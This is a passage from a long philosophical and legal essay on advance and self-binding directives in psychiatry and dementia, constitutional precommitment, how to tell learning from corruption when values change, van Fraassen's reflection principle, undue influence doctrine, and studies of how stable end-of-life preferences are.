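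English and Welsh law gives such directives much less force. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people refuse treatment in advance, but a self-binding directive requests it. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a specialist social worker, must agree that detention is necessary and lawful. Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues reported in *Ulysses looks back* (February 2026) that self-binding directives had no legal support in England and Wales. Patients can still write down when they would want an assessment, how to tell that they have lost capacity and what is likely to happen if nobody admits them. Assessors should take this into account as evidence, but they reach their own decision.

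In Germany, a patient can bind psychiatrists in advance to withhold treatment rather than give it. Gloeckler and Scholten explain that a valid advance refusal holds even during involuntary commitment, and even if treatment would be in the patient's clinical interests. German doctors may therefore have to detain someone who is dangerous to others without giving him the treatment that would allow them to release him.

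### What the evidence covers

Most of the literature on self-binding directives consists of argument. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, searched for academic articles up to March 2022 and screened more than 2,500 after removing duplicates. They ended up with 50, of which only seven offered empirical evidence for their conclusions. The reviewers recorded every reason that an article mentioned, whether or not its authors agreed with it. These were the most common:

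| For | Articles | Against | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes autonomy | 38 (76%) | Diminishes autonomy | 26 (52%) |
| Promotes well-being and reduces harm | 24 (48%) | Too difficult to implement | 21 (42%) |
| Improves relationships | 15 (30%) | Capacity is hard to assess | 18 (36%) |
| Makes coercion easier to justify | 14 (28%) | Unclear which self has authority | 18 (36%) |

These figures measure how much attention a reason has received, not how good it is. Autonomy can rank first among the reasons on both sides because writers mean different things by the word. Doctors reduce autonomy whenever they enforce a directive if it means the freedom to do what one wants at the moment, but they may increase it if it means living by one's considered judgments and long-term plans. Stephenson and colleagues say that a patient thinking of signing needs to ask which kind matters more to him.

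In a survey that Gergel, Das and colleagues published in 2021, 463 of 565 people in the United Kingdom with bipolar disorder (82%) endorsed self-binding directives. Of those 463, 411 (89%) gave their distorted thinking when unwell as a reason. Another 38 respondents said they kept their capacity during episodes, and 26 of them did not endorse the directives. So support depends heavily on whether people think illness impairs their judgment.

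Most people presumably answered the survey while fairly well, so the result mainly reflects what earlier selves want. It also doesn't show that 82% would sign. In a 2023 review, Stephenson and colleagues note that surveys on mental health directives in general find strong support but little use.

The first published case report of a self-binding directive in use describes a woman given the pseudonym Jessica. She was in her fifties, had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and was about to start a new job, which she feared losing if she became manic. An independent facilitator helped her draft the document. Her psychiatrist then postponed the meeting to complete it because Jessica was depressed and seemed unable to imagine getting better. She finished it in August 2021, after recovering. She told an interviewer that if she contradicted the plan when unwell, staff should follow what she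 wrote "in my sane mind".

When the mania returned, Jessica at first endorsed the document. As the mania grew worse, she rejected the document and argued that it was invalid because she had been depressed when she made it. She was partly right, since depression had interrupted the drafting, but the document included her own note that her thinking had cleared and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity. Doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she said they had been right to follow her earlier wishes. She kept the self-binding part and asked for other changes, including that staff call the police to an assessment only if necessary, because the presence of the police had frightened her.

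Jessica's case has all four features of the Ulysses case, but the report can't show how often that happens. The researchers chose her partly because she had relapsed during the study and wanted to publish her story. More worryingly, Stephenson and colleagues count at least 13 professionals in their 2026 case report who dealt with Jessica on her way into hospital, and only two of them referred to her document when planning treatment. Both came from a team whose members had worked on the project. The average document in the pilot took 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician. That is a modest amount of time, but it achieves little if hardly anyone reads the document.

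### Coercion

Critics worry about pressure on the patient to sign, as well as the force staff may use later. Doctors who can detain a patient have power over him even when they only make suggestions, and relatives may want him to sign for their own peace of mind. Gergel and Owen reply that patients like P already face compulsory treatment, when and how other people choose, and that a directive gives them some say. They would keep the clinician closely involved, because relatives may also apply pressure and usually know less about the illness. An independent facilitator like Jessica's seems a sensible addition, since a patient may find it hard to refuse his own psychiatrist's suggestion.

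A more philosophical objection comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would give up the freedom that made his consent worth respecting. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, agree with Mill about slavery but point out that a Ulysses contract restricts someone only for a time, and that he can cancel it after treatment. They also adapt a safeguard from Dresser that would let the patient state how much restraint he is willing to undergo. Staff would have to abandon the plan if carrying it out required more force than that.

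These replies work best when the treatment is short and the patient really can cancel the contract afterwards. They would be much weaker if doctors kept finding reasons to extend his stay, so the Dutch rules require the patient to set a limit in advance.

### Binding a later self who still has capacity

In their 2023 review, Stephenson and colleagues distinguish capacity-sensitive directives, which apply only when the patient lacks capacity, from capacity-insensitive ones, which apply even if he still has it. P's doctors would use a capacity-sensitive directive. Many objections, including Mill's, are really to the capacity-insensitive kind.

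Standing and Lawlor defend that more controversial kind. They focus on a stage they call spiraling, when a patient shows signs of an approaching relapse but can still pass a capacity test. Treatment at this stage may prevent the relapse, but by the time he fails the test, the damage may have started. They would let doctors enforce the contract during this period unless there is enough evidence that he has genuinely changed his mind.

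They argue in part that capacity comes in degrees. A spiraling patient may have enough for ordinary purposes and still have less than he had when he signed. Doctors could compare the two levels, or demand a higher level than usual from a patient who wants to go back on a contract. But most people's capacity varies from day to day. Suppose a man has twice run away from an operation out of fear, and signs a form telling the staff to hold him down next time. He is probably thinking less clearly outside the operating room than when he signed. If he says no, and understands what he is refusing, most of us would expect the surgeon to stop.

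Standing and Lawlor also compare the spiraling patient to a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A bystander who can't warn him may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, then let him go if he does. Doctors likewise can't tell at first whether a patient has changed his mind or is becoming ill, so they may treat him and ask him what he wants once he is stable. The comparison fails because weeks of medication, unlike a moment's restraint, may change the patient's mind. His answer afterwards therefore doesn't show what he thought when he refused.

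Their most practical suggestion is to look at how the patient tries to withdraw. Someone who makes an appointment to cancel his contract has probably thought about it, while someone who stops taking his medication, gets arrested and only then says he no longer agrees with the contract probably hasn't. Doctors should also ask whether he has reconsidered the plan and can give reasons, instead of judging whether his decision is right. This is useful evidence, but some people only take a decision seriously when they are about to face its consequences, so a last-minute refusal can still be sincere.

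Gergel and Owen's restriction to patients who have lost capacity is easier to defend, but if P still has capacity during the days when early treatment would help him most, his doctors must let him refuse it and perhaps watch him lose his belongings again. Gergel and Owen hope to shorten that period by detecting the loss of capacity sooner. Standing and Lawlor would override P's refusal even while he has capacity. This goes further than Dworkin, who lets a competent person's present decision replace his earlier one.

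### Which self is authentic?

Defenders often say that the well self is the real one. P speaks of crossing a bridge in his mind to a place where he is no longer rational, and Jessica says it's as if another personality takes over. Gergel and Owen support the defenders' view by appealing to consistency over time. P's concern for his family and his safety returns after every episode, whereas his manic enthusiasms don't last.

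Consistency is useful evidence of what someone cares about, but it can't be the whole explanation. If a man were manic for nine months of every year, that would not make mania his true self. Some patients also value mania and regard it as part of who they are. Signing a directive is voluntary, so a patient who feels that way while he is well can decline. That protects people whose well and manic selves agree, but it doesn't help a manic self who wants to stay manic after the well self has signed.

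A better defense is that the well P is better placed than the manic P to judge whether he should be treated, whichever of them is more authentic. The well P remembers being manic and can explain why the manic P refuses treatment. The manic P also remembers his earlier episodes, but he can't take seriously the possibility that he is having another one. This defense would fail if the manic P could consider his diagnosis and its likely consequences and still prefer to go untreated, but then he might well have capacity, in which case Gergel and Owen's scheme would let him refuse.

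### Constitutions

People have long compared constitutions to the ropes that held Ulysses. Spinoza mentioned the kings of Persia, who were worshiped as gods but could not repeal laws they had established. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster suggested that democratic electorates bind themselves against their own impulsiveness. They might set up an independent central bank because they expect to be tempted to meddle with interest rates, or require large majorities to change certain laws.

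Elster later withdrew much of this. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities, rather than themselves. A party that expects to lose the next election, for example, has a motive to put its favorite policies beyond the winners' reach. It is also harder to identify what makes a constitution binding. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks why a popular president would obey constitutional limits that stand in his way, when he has no crew to restrain him as Ulysses did.

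adambrown.info's *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* summarizes an essay in which Stephen Holmes defends constitutional precommitment. Holmes accepts that constitutions bind later generations without their consent, but argues that an inherited constitution also protects the procedures they need to deliberate. This is a good reason to entrench elections and free speech, but it doesn't explain why one generation's view of gun ownership or taxation should bind the next.

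The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a deeper objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses was sure that going to the Sirens would be a mistake and feared only that he would do it anyway. But citizens adopting a constitution disagree about what rights people have, and they go on disagreeing afterwards. A later majority that reads the evidence differently or finds other arguments more convincing has not given in to temptation. Calling its opinion a lapse assumes that the earlier majority was right, which is the point in dispute.

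Waldron imagines a woman named Bridget, who is torn between different religious views. She commits herself to a fundamentalist faith, locks up her library of theology and gives the key to a friend, with instructions never to return it even if she asks. A few months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. Waldron thinks the friend should hand it over, because refusing would mean taking sides between two of Bridget's selves, neither of whom is drunk, addicted or ill.

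P's doctors can answer Waldron, because they have evidence of illness that doesn't depend on disagreeing with P about how to live. Anna has no such evidence about Pyotr, who may have come to his new politics by ordinary reflection, as Bridget came to her doubts. A patient who is well again but still wishes that his doctors had left him manic is a harder case. His refusal began during an illness, but he stands by it now that he is well. If he wants to cancel his directive before the next episode, his doctors should let him.

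## Telling learning from corruption when values change

The friend who holds the key to Bridget's library has no evidence of illness. To judge between the Bridget who locked the books away and the Bridget who wants them back, she must decide whether the later one has learned something or lost something. People who side with the earlier self usually see the change as damage, while those who side with the later self usually see it as growth, or at least as no worse than other changes.

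### The symmetry problem

Suppose Ruth leaves a strict church at thirty. At forty she sees this as growing up, though at twenty she would have seen it as moral decline. She now approves of the change partly because it gave her the values by which she judges it, and she might approve just as warmly if charming friends had talked her into something shallow. Her disapproval at twenty may have come from ignorance, since she had never lived outside the church, and she might have disapproved just as strongly of a change for the better.

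The later self's approval of a change in values is evidence of learning only if people who have learned something approve more often than people whose values have been corrupted. Suppose 90% of people who have learned something approve of the change afterwards, and 80% of people who have been corrupted do too. An observer who starts with even odds and hears that Ruth approves should be only about 53% confident that she has learned something. That the engineer now finds his old rule fussy is similarly weak evidence that he has learned something.

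Even choosing an option can make a person approve of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. Later research suggests that this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and that people are partly learning what they like. The effect is another reason why the later self's approval proves little, though it doesn't show that she is mistaken.

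A person's testimony about her change of values is stronger evidence when it goes against the values she holds at the time. If the older Ruth thinks that leaving the church made her colder, her new values don't explain away her regret. Her departure also looks less like corruption if the younger Ruth already suspected that her church was wrong about some things. Often, though, each self just endorses her own values.

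We could instead trust whichever self understands both sides. Franklin-Hall does something like this when he asks whether a person can still appreciate what she used to value. The older Ruth remembers what prayer gave her, while the younger Ruth could only guess at life without it. This test favors the older Ruth, although people who leave a religion may remember it in ways believers would not recognize. In dementia, perhaps neither self understands both sides, since the earlier one has never lived with the disease and the later one may not recall what she feared.

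### Transformative experience

In *Whose Preferences?*, the philosopher L. A. Paul describes what she calls transformative experiences. Such an experience teaches a person what it is like to be the person she will become, which she could not have known beforehand, and also changes some of the central things she cares about. Paul's examples include having a first child, fighting in a war, gaining sight after a life of blindness, and religious conversion.

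Transformative experiences make it hard to decide in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and picking the preferred one. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't imagine what motherhood will be like for her. Even if she could, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her present preferences or by those she would have as a mother.

Walsh applies this idea to dementia. She argues that the disease changes a patient's cognitive capacities so deeply that it counts as a transformative experience. She considers the resulting changes of preference legitimate and concludes that clinicians should give the new preferences moral weight. Her main example is Mrs. Black, who had asked for no life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognize her friends and family. Mrs. Black reaches that point, but she is happy and wants to be treated.

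Paul finds Walsh's analysis plausible. She adds that Mrs. Black has no higher-order preference (a preference about which of her preferences should prevail) that could resolve the conflict. Davis would look for one in what Mrs. Black wanted before her illness. But a wish that only her earlier self holds can't settle the conflict neutrally. In Paul's view, there is no time-independent fact about what Mrs. Black prefers, only what she preferred before and what she prefers now. Relatives should therefore not treat the directive as a guide to what she really wants, or blame themselves if they can't reconcile it with her present wishes.

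This describes the symmetry between Mrs. Black's earlier and present selves well, but gives no reason to favor either one. If there is no neutral fact about what she prefers, her present wish is also only one self's preference. Calling the experience transformative doesn't make the change legitimate either. A soldier who comes home from a war thinking that cruelty is normal has also discovered something he could not have imagined and come to care about different things. Walsh therefore needs a further reason to think that dementia is more like parenthood than like a brutalizing war.

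Persad (2020) argues in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* that, on Paul's theory, people should choose or reject a transformative experience according to whether they value the discovery it brings, so someone who doesn't value it has good reason to avoid it. He makes this point against Walsh, who suggests that the rational response to dementia is to let one's new preferences reveal themselves as the disease unfolds. Persad also endorses an objection to Paul by the philosopher Agnes Callard, who notes that a woman may want to discover what motherhood is like but not what emigration or dementia is like. A directive can express that kind of selective refusal.

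Persad also doubts that life with dementia is as hard to imagine as Walsh claims. Some dementias are reversible, so people who have recovered could describe what theirs was like. Their reports would be valuable, but they would rely on memories of a time when memory was failing, and they might reveal little about the last stages of an irreversible disease.

Persad also notes that one can give the later preferences some weight and still give the directive more. Mrs. Black is in the middle stage of dementia, when she can still say what she wants, whereas Dworkin's argument concerns severe dementia. A defender of Dworkin could therefore accept much of what Walsh says about Mrs. Black and still favor enforcing directives later in the disease.

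### Deferring to a later belief

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about beliefs, where it is easier to say what going wrong means. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people should treat their future selves as experts. His reflection principle is

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)=r$$

Here *P*₀ is how confident a person is now, *P*₁ is how confident she will be later, and *A* is any claim. In words, her confidence in *A* now, on the supposition that she will later be confident in it to degree *r*, should also be *r*.

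Suppose Nadia is waiting for the results of a biopsy. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that tomorrow, having read the report, she will be 90% sure the lump is malignant, and a two-in-three chance that she will be sure it isn't. Under the reflection principle, her confidence today should be the average of these, weighted by how likely each is:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0=0.3$$

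If someone trustworthy tells Nadia only that she will be 90% confident tomorrow, she should become 90% confident today. This seems right, because tomorrow she will know everything she knows now and will also have read the report.

The reflection principle fails when a person expects something to distort her judgment. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take LSQ tonight, you know that you will be 99% confident tomorrow. According to the principle, you should then be 99% confident now, but knowing that you will take a drug is no evidence that you can fly.

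Memory loss causes a similar failure. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget tonight's dinner and remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten. Your later confidence that you had spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but you should not doubt now that you are eating it. Your later self has less evidence but has not been deceived. This case is closer to dementia than the LSQ case is, because a patient with dementia may drop an earlier conviction after forgetting what supported it.

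Van Fraassen defended his principle with a betting argument. Suppose you know you will take LSQ. Today you think your chance of being able to fly is 1%, so you are willing to sell, for one cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if you can fly. Tomorrow, under the drug, you will be willing to pay 99 cents for an identical ticket. The two tickets cancel out, so you lose 98 cents whether or not you can fly. Van Fraassen took such guaranteed losses as a sign of irrationality. Briggs replies that they may show only self-doubt, because someone who expects to think badly tomorrow need not be thinking badly today. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a response to Briggs, says that many of the counterexamples Briggs lists need adjusting before they work, but accepts that a person can violate the principle without being incoherent.

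Briggs keeps the principle but adds two conditions. The person must be certain that her later self will respond to new evidence in the way she now thinks is right, and that whatever her later self takes as evidence will be true. LSQ violates the first condition if it makes people more confident than their evidence warrants, and the second if it makes them believe false things that would be evidence that they can fly.

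Few people can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a rule for partial trust:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)=r-D_r$$

*D*ᵣ is the amount by which you expect to be overconfident if your confidence ends up at *r*. Suppose Persi, a persuasive magician, may tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure he knows, and otherwise he will guess. If he reports heads, you will become certain of it. But by your present standards his report justifies only 95% confidence, since he will be right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses. So *D*ᵣ is 0.05, and on the supposition that you will become certain of heads, you should now be 95% confident of it.

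One of Briggs's examples comes closest to a change of values. An agnostic is thinking of joining a doctoral program at William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects to become 90% confident that God exists if she enrolls. She should count her future faith as evidence if she thinks the program would make her sensitive to evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks it would spoil her standards. If she suspects a mixture of the two, she should give her future faith partial weight. Briggs's rule makes clear what she has to estimate, but she must still decide how far to trust the program.

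### From beliefs to values

The principle carries over fairly well to desires that depend on beliefs. *Desire Reflection* states a version in which an outcome's desirability is *x*, on the supposition that one will later desire it to degree *x*. The proof treats the later desire as the one the person's present outlook supports, given some new evidence. Suppose a woman learns that after visiting a company she will want to work there much more than she does now, because the work is more interesting than she thinks. This gives her a reason to want the job more now. But if she will want it more because the visit will make her care about money instead of friendship, the proof doesn't apply.

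Changes in what people care about for its own sake are harder to handle. If Nadia knew that she would rationally become certain of something tomorrow, she would have no reason to doubt it today. But Pyotr can predict that he will be bourgeois at fifty without having any reason to be bourgeois at twenty-five, unless he thinks his older self will know better.

Briggs's correction also relies on the earlier self's standards, because *D*ᵣ measures how far the later belief departs from what the earlier self thinks the evidence supports. That is tolerable for beliefs, since both selves are trying to get the facts right and either can be tested. Someone who thinks he can fly, for example, can test that belief by jumping from a low wall. But if we measured a change of values by how far it departs from the earlier self's values, almost every change would count as a distortion, while almost none would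 if we used the later self's values.

Briggs's conditions would apply directly to values if values were beliefs about what is objectively good, but Pettigrew denies that they are. This disagreement makes less practical difference than it seems to, because even if there are facts about whether Ruth should have left her church, nobody can check them the way Nadia's doctor can check a biopsy result. Either way, we have to judge the change largely by how it happened.

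### Marks of legitimate change

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts by the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann, claims that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She makes the same case in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, from the premises that values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. For her, a change's legitimacy depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good.

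Ammann's examples all concern jazz, so that nobody's verdict depends on which value was acquired. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and comes to love the music. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after an online recommendation system supplies one video after another. Ammann regards Daniel's change as largely legitimate, Elsa's as largely illegitimate, and Finley's as partly legitimate and partly not. She suggests that the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She offers this as a starting point rather than a full account.

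Sergeant would object that a value's origin doesn't matter, only whether the person affirms it. But Elsa affirms her love of jazz as sincerely as Daniel does, so anyone who thinks something is wrong with her change needs a test based on more than affirmation.

One possible test is that a change in values is legitimate if the earlier self would have agreed to the process that caused it. This fits Daniel, who agreed to what changed him, and Elsa, who would presumably have refused had she known the cult's methods. But it gives the wrong answer about Bridget. In her fundamentalist period she would have refused to reopen her library, although reading is an ordinary way to find out that one is mistaken. The test makes the narrowest convictions the hardest to leave legitimately. It can also be too permissive, because someone may agree to each stage of a religious retreat, including the lack of sleep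 and the isolation from friends, and come home devoted to its leader.

It is also unclear what we should imagine telling the earlier self. If we tell her how she will end up, she will judge the process by her old values and reject anything that leads away from them. If we don't tell her, her agreement is uninformed.

Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's preferences to be "epistemically grounded" and "bounded against manipulation", which suggests that legitimate changes come through reasons or facts. But people can also use facts to manipulate. A recruiter for an extremist movement might show a lonely young man a hundred accurate reports of crimes by immigrants, and nothing else about immigrants. The young man has responded to true evidence, but the recruiter chose it to mislead him.

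The test also rejects many changes that people welcome. Children who have to share their toys often come to care about fairness before they can follow an argument for it. Kanwal and Tran trace back to Aristotle the idea that moral education should shape desire through habit. Becoming a parent or losing one can change what a person cares about without giving her anything she could call a reason. We could count such experiences as a kind of insight, but then we would need a way to tell insight from mere effect, which the test was supposed to provide.

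Whether a change can be undone is not a reliable sign of whether it was learning or corruption. A reversible change seems safer because the person can correct a mistake, but the change may also remove their desire to correct it. A man who has developed a passion for online gambling can delete the app any day, but he no longer wants to. Some legitimate changes are also hard to reverse. A woman who visits a slaughterhouse and stops eating meat may never see steak the same way again, and few people would call her change illegitimate for that reason.

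Ammann's version is better because it is about being able to steer the process while it is happening. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any point, even if he can't now make himself find jazz boring again. Still, some ordinary changes, such as those that follow a bereavement, can't be stopped halfway.

**Reasons that outsiders can follow.** Outsiders whose values have not changed may help break the symmetry between the earlier and later selves. If Ruth's old friends stayed in the church but can see why she left, her change is unlikely to be the work of a cult. Paul's examples are a problem for this test, though. A soldier may come back from a war convinced that no cause could justify what he saw, and friends who stayed at home may not be able to follow his reasons.

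Outsiders also have their own prejudices. In a segregated town, the neighbors would easily understand a young man who came to despise black people, but might not understand why his sister came to want segregation ended. People who have not changed often share the earlier self's outlook, so they can give the same answer the earlier self would have given.

**No steering by those who gain.** It seems reasonable to distrust a change in values when the people who caused it profit from it. Elsa's cult gains a member, and the company behind Finley's videos earns money from the time Finley spends watching. But the friend who took Daniel to the concert also gains a companion, and parents gain from raising considerate children. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions deliberately shape preferences when schools teach tolerance or health services discourage smoking. Society benefits from both, and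 few people think either is illegitimate.

A change can also be harmful when nobody steered it. Changes caused by dementia, a brain tumor or lead poisoning all pass this test, as would those caused by LSQ if someone swallowed it by accident. The test can identify one cause of corruption, but passing it does not show that a change was learning.

The five tests go wrong in different cases, so their agreement is evidence of whether a change is legitimate, though none of them defines legitimacy. Daniel passes most of the tests and Elsa fails most. Mrs. Black's results are mixed. She did not agree to dementia, no reason or fact persuaded her to drop her earlier wish, and she can't reverse the change. But anyone can understand why a happy woman wants to live, and nobody manipulated her into wanting to. People who think she has lost something will stress how the change came about, while those who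 would treat her will stress how easy her present wish is to understand.

### Undue influence

Courts regularly decide whether a change of mind was a person's own, because people change their wills or give away property late in life, often in favor of someone who looks after them. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a gift or a will that resulted from improper pressure or an abuse of trust. The court doesn't ask whether the new arrangement is fair. As Persad remarks, even wills that divide property in morally unfair ways should normally stand.

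In the 1868 English case *Hall v Hall*, the judge distinguished persuasion from coercion. Relatives may appeal to a person's affection, gratitude or pity when she makes her will, but they may not use pressure that overpowers her without convincing her. This is close to the test of reasons and facts, and it is just as hard to apply when the person is dead and most of the conversations took place in private.

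When it is unclear whether someone chose freely, the law often relies on the burden of proof. If someone challenges a lifetime gift in England, the court presumes undue influence when the giver placed trust in the recipient and the gift calls for an explanation. The recipient can rebut this by showing that the giver acted freely, for instance after taking independent advice. In some relationships, such as those between solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court assumes the recipient had influence without requiring proof of it. Putting the burden on recipients makes sense, because they usually know best what happened and benefit most if the facts stay unclear.

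*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows how this works when someone's values change twice. A woman joined a Protestant sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave its superior her property. The sisterhood's rules barred her from seeking outside advice without permission. Some years later she left, became a Roman Catholic, and eventually sued to recover part of what she had given. The Court of Appeal thought she could have undone the gifts, because she made them under the superior's influence and without access to independent advice. But most of the judges held that she had waited too long after leaving.

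The court looked at the conditions under which the woman made the gifts and at what she did once she was free of them, so it did not have to decide whether her devout or her disillusioned self had the better values. A person can judge an influence better after time away from it, with access to other advice, than while still under it. This partly answers the symmetry problem, but only for influences a person can leave.

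The rules for wills differ from those for gifts and vary between jurisdictions. English courts have traditionally not presumed undue influence over a will, so whoever challenges the will must prove it. A separate rule applies in suspicious circumstances, such as when someone who inherits under the will prepared it. The people relying on the will must then show that its maker knew and approved of its contents. Canadian law is similar. In *Vout v Hay* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held that suspicious circumstances can require proof of knowledge, approval and capacity, but that the burden of proving undue influence stays with the challenger.

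In many American states, the court presumes undue influence if the main beneficiary had a confidential relationship with the person who made the will and the circumstances were suspicious. Suspicious circumstances can include a beneficiary who helped to arrange the will, secrecy or haste, the maker's frailty, and a sharp break with earlier plans. In some states the beneficiary must then disprove undue influence. In others, the beneficiary only has to produce some evidence against it, and the challenger still has to prove the case.

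If a later will fails, an earlier one may take effect, because the clause that revoked it has failed too. The earlier will may still fail, for example because the maker validly revoked it by tearing it up or because it was the product of someone else's influence. When it does stand, it stands because it is the maker's last valid decision, and the court need not find that she was wiser when she wrote it.

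Treating a directive like an earlier will would favor the earlier self whenever the later wish looked suspect. But the doctrine guards against people who exploit a relationship, and no such person caused Mrs. Black's dementia or her enjoyment of her days. The doctrine is more useful for checking what others report about her wishes, since her heirs may inherit sooner if her carers follow the directive, and a private nursing home may keep earning fees if they don't.

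## How well people foresee what they will later want

Dresser doubts that people who sign dementia directives know enough about their own future to make decisions about it. This is partly a psychological claim, and researchers have tested parts of it. The results matter most to people who treat an earlier decision as evidence, because the evidence is stronger if preferences are steady and forecasts are accurate. They matter less to Dworkin, who thinks competent people are entitled to make foolish or badly informed choices about their own lives.

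### Asking the same question twice

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to measure stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally steadier among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. Refusals of treatment were steadier than requests for it. The reviewers couldn't calculate an overall rate because the studies differed too much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability.

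*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a newer review by Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. But the reviewers counted a patient as unstable after even one change, and some studies interviewed patients as many as seven times.

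Counting any change makes a large difference. Suppose a patient's real preference never changes, but at each interview she has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer. The probability that she appears to change at least once in *n* interviews is

$$1-0.9^{n}-0.1^{n}$$

This is 18% for two interviews and 52% for seven. Murali and colleagues did find more instability in studies with more interviews. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional interview.

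Some of the changes had identifiable causes. In one of the studies, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift toward quality of life over length of life. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive treatment. In a study that NEJM Clinician describes, Yale researchers interviewed 189 people with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease at least every four months and asked what burdens and risks they would accept to avoid death. Many patients went back and forth, including many whose health was stable, which suggests that passing influences affected their answers. This weakens the authority of any single earlier answer, but it doesn't favor the latest one, because a passing mood may have produced that too.

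Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on recorded preferences. That is good advice for patients who will still have capacity, but less helpful for Margo, who can't make a new competent decision when she catches pneumonia.

Refusals of treatment are more stable than requests for it, which matters because most dementia directives are refusals. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers that about 600 older Americans gave in 2012 and 2018 when asked whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were near death and either severely disabled or in severe pain. For disability, 86% gave the same answer both times, and for pain, 76% did. Among those who first refused treatment, 92% gave the same answer for disability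 and 86% for pain. If this group resembled the national sample, only about half of those who first wanted treatment still wanted it six years later. A directive that demands every treatment is therefore weaker evidence of what a person will later want than one that refuses treatment.

Neither of those scenarios is about dementia, but a study of 818 physicians, with an average age of 69, came closer. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers asked them to imagine irreversible brain damage that left them unable to speak understandably or recognize people, perhaps for a long time. The physicians answered in 1999 and again three years later. Medical Xpress' *End-of-life preferences appear to remain stable as health declines* (2008) reports that most did not change their preferences, even if their own health had declined. Those who wanted aggressive care, and those without directives, were the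 most likely to change. Physicians have probably seen patients in such a state, so their preferences may be steadier than other people's.

Judgments about whether such a life is worth living seem less stable. In a study by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues, older adults rated various conditions as better or worse than death, then rated them again later. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports the results for four very severe conditions, including being unable to reason or remember. Of the people who first rated a condition as worse than death, between a quarter and a third later rated it as better. Some probably thought at first that the condition was only slightly worse than death, so a small shift was enough to change their rating. Even so, a directive based only on the belief that dementia is worse than death may express a view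 that the person would have dropped while still competent.

People who had signed directives reported the greatest stability. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed more than 5,700 Dutch directive holders for six years. In each survey, about 97% to 98% of those who had recently been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement said their preferences had stayed the same or become stronger. The participants belonged to two associations with strong views about the end of life, one promoting a self-chosen death and the other Christian. Members who left their association also left the study, so the study may have lost some people who changed their minds.

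All these studies favor the earlier self to some extent, but most of them measure choices about treatment rather than the values behind those choices. In the 39 studies reviewed in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025), 26 of the 48 measures concerned particular treatments and only four concerned general goals of care. Few of the participants were over eighty. The studies also can't follow a preference into severe dementia. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that researchers mostly use hypothetical scenarios because there is no way to determine which treatments incapacitated patients want. A woman who refuses antibiotics at sixty and again at seventy shows that she is consistent while competent, which nobody in the dispute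 about Margo denies.

### Misremembered preferences

Van Wijmen and colleagues asked people whether their preferences had changed, instead of comparing their answers over time. This works only if people remember what they used to want. The Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* describes a study by Ditto and the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus that casts doubt on whether they do. They asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they became seriously ill. A year later, about a third had changed their minds, but most of them believed their wishes had stayed the same.

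Mood may contribute to such mistakes. In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, Sharman (2011) put people into a positive or negative mood and asked them to accept or refuse treatments in imaginary situations, such as tube feeding during a coma. Four weeks later she put them into the same or the opposite mood and asked again. A negative mood at the second session encouraged people to change their decisions and was associated with false memories of their original ones. Because the situations were imaginary, the experiment can't show how often this happens to patients.

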